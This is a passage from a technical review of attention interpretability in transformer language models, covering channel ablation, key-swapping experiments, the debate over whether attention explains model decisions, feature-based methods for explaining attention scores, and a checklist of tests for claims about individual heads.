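Setting the large channel to zero in every key drops the sink's share of attention to under 2% and raises C's to 86%. The channel held almost no information that distinguishes A, B, C and D, but removing it makes the head add much more of C's value to the residual stream than it used to. Later layers then receive input unlike anything in training. If the model fails, the cause may be that unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information stored in the channel.

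Replacing a channel with its average is a common alternative to zeroing, but it does not always help. In this example, replacing the key channel with its average gives exactly the same attention weights as zeroing it, because either way the channel has one value for all tokens. Averaging does help in the queries, because an average of −0.5 preserves the sink's advantage.

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by swapping parts of two keys. To move the attention from one token to another, they exchange only the components in a chosen subspace:

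k′_A = k_A + P(k_C − k_A),  k′_C = k_C + P(k_A − k_C)

where P projects a vector onto the subspace. A component that both keys share drops out of the difference and stays in place. In the four-token example, swapping the small channel between C and D moves most of the attention to D, while swapping the large channel leaves C in the lead. In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps in a five-dimensional subspace for categories moved much more attention than swaps in random subspaces of the same size. They did not move all of it, so the head must also use other information.

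In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a model that classifies news using a user's history. Hiding the history from the finished model lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the original. The larger drop includes the effect of removing something the model was trained to use. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast between a finished model and a newly trained one when they stopped the rotation of certain pairs.

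### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were asking whether attention explains a model's decisions before they began studying massive values. Most early experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then combine the words with a single layer of attention.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with a measure of how strongly each word affected the output. On IMDB film reviews, the two rankings of words had a correlation of only 0.37, where 1 would mean identical order. They also often found very different attention weights that led to nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the model's output stayed at 0.01 when they moved the attention from "waste" to "was".

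Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer and checked whether the classification changed. In 84–90% of the texts, removing the item with the most attention made no difference, and neither did removing a random one. Ranking items by gradients instead of attention often meant that fewer had to be removed to change the classification. They concluded that attention predicts importance, but noisily. After each removal they rescaled the remaining weights, because the summary of the text would otherwise have shrunk in a way that never happened in training. Experiments that zero massive values need a similar precaution.

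Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that the alternative weights came from a separate search on each text and not from any trained model. They trained a model to produce alternative weights consistently, then used these weights to guide a simpler classifier that sees each word without context. On IMDB, the classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. They argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

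Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned to transformers and pointed out that a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. They measured the length of

a(m, n) f(x_n)

where f applies the value and output matrices. In BERT, a language model from Google, the marker that separates passages gets large weights but contributes little, because heads that attend to it strongly tend to have short vectors for it. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and close to zero for ordinary words.

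Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that attention weights can carry information to later layers, in addition to marking which words matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate has neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

Most of this debate is about the step from attention weights to the model's output. Massive values affect an earlier step, from queries and keys to weights, so they can mislead a researcher even when the weights explain the output well. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure is still useful for models with massive values because it identifies heads that attend mostly to a sink and take almost nothing from it.

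### Explaining scores through learned features

More recent methods try to explain why a head attends to a token. Many use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "first name".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write the residual stream vectors at the query's and key's positions as

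x = (sum of active features) + b + e

where b is a constant bias and e is the part that the features miss. Multiplying out the score then gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms that involve b or e. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", the relevant heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature at "Sally" in 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

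The bias terms correspond roughly to the fixed centres of queries and keys. Ignoring rotation, the key's bias adds the same amount to every key's score, so it cancels in the softmax, but the query's bias does not. Kamath and colleagues found informative terms that pair the query's bias with features of the key, including some in heads that generally favour names or correct answers in multiple-choice questions. But their method ranks terms by size, so a term that is the same for every key could appear near the top without affecting attention. They acknowledge that the method does not directly explain competition between tokens, and they mention rotary encoding only in a footnote.

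Lee and colleagues do not need a dictionary of features. They multiply queries by keys that match in some respect, such as category, and by keys that do not, and average each set of products:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ for matching keys − average of q kᵀ for other keys

A constant in all the keys appears in both averages, so it cancels in ΔC. A constant in the queries can remain, because it multiplies the difference between the two groups of keys. The main directions of ΔC then show where the head compares the chosen property.

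They also split individual scores into the parts that these directions explain and an unexplained remainder. This step uses the original keys, so the scores again include constants that are the same for every token. These constants don't affect attention, but they may make up part of a large remainder. Subtracting each part's average over the tokens would show how much of the remainder affects attention.

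*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses a method that needs no input text to look for features that attract attention. The method passes each feature's direction through the next layer's W_Q and W_K, computes scores between all pairs of features and applies a softmax. A feature is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten largest attention weights it receives from queries average more than 25%.

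Each hub was tested by removing it from the model's residual stream on a real text and measuring how much the attention from later tokens changed. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a hub typically changed this attention 9 to 37 times as much as removing another feature active at the same position. For features that concentrate a query's attention on a few keys, the ratio was between 43 and 2,161.

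These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The hubs' absolute effects were small, mostly around 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of attention per later token. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two features' directions, but not how strongly the features were active. Each test text was the one that activated the hub most, so removing the hub probably removed a larger vector. A fairer control would match the size of the vector removed.

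The study explains Llama's negative average scores at nearly every layer by noting that constants cancel. It writes out the bias terms but leaves them out of the analysis. Leaving out a constant in the keys is harmless, but a constant in the queries could give certain keys high scores with almost every query, which is what a key hub is supposed to be. The formula also omits rotation, so it only describes scores at distance zero.

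| Method | Constant in the keys | Constant in the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Kept as a bias term, although the softmax cancels it | Kept as a bias term |
| Lee and colleagues | Drops out of ΔC but returns in the score breakdown | Can remain |
| Liu and Deng | Omitted, without harm | Omitted, which may affect which features count as hubs |

Other work in this area faces similar difficulties. An early paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), traced attention to individual features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes this easier by first training the model to use sparser attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that a score may depend on the balance of many positive and negative terms. With 50 active features at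 each position, there are 2,500 terms, and the largest may not determine the score.

### Checks for a claim about attention

Suppose a researcher claims that a head finds the person a question asks about, because that person's name gets 60% of its attention. The following checks would separate this claim from simpler explanations:

| Check | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Multiply the weight by the length of the transformed value vector | The name accounts for much of the head's output |
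| Move the name to other distances | The attention follows the name |
| Ask about someone else in the same text | The attention moves to the other person's name |
| Subtract each rotary pair's average contribution, with and without the sink | Some pairs still favour this name over other names |
| Swap the relevant part of two names' keys | Both the attention and the model's answer change |
| Make a different swap that changes the scores by as much | The answer changes much less |

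The third check matters most for a head with massive values, because a steady query component can give names high attention scores whatever the question is. Such a head would pass the first two checks.

Even a head that passes all six may do other things on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues found that a head known for measuring the width of lines also connects the pieces of long words and of years. It did so strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention maps nor the feature analysis had shown. The choice of head also needs checking, since different methods of finding retrieval heads can produce very different lists.
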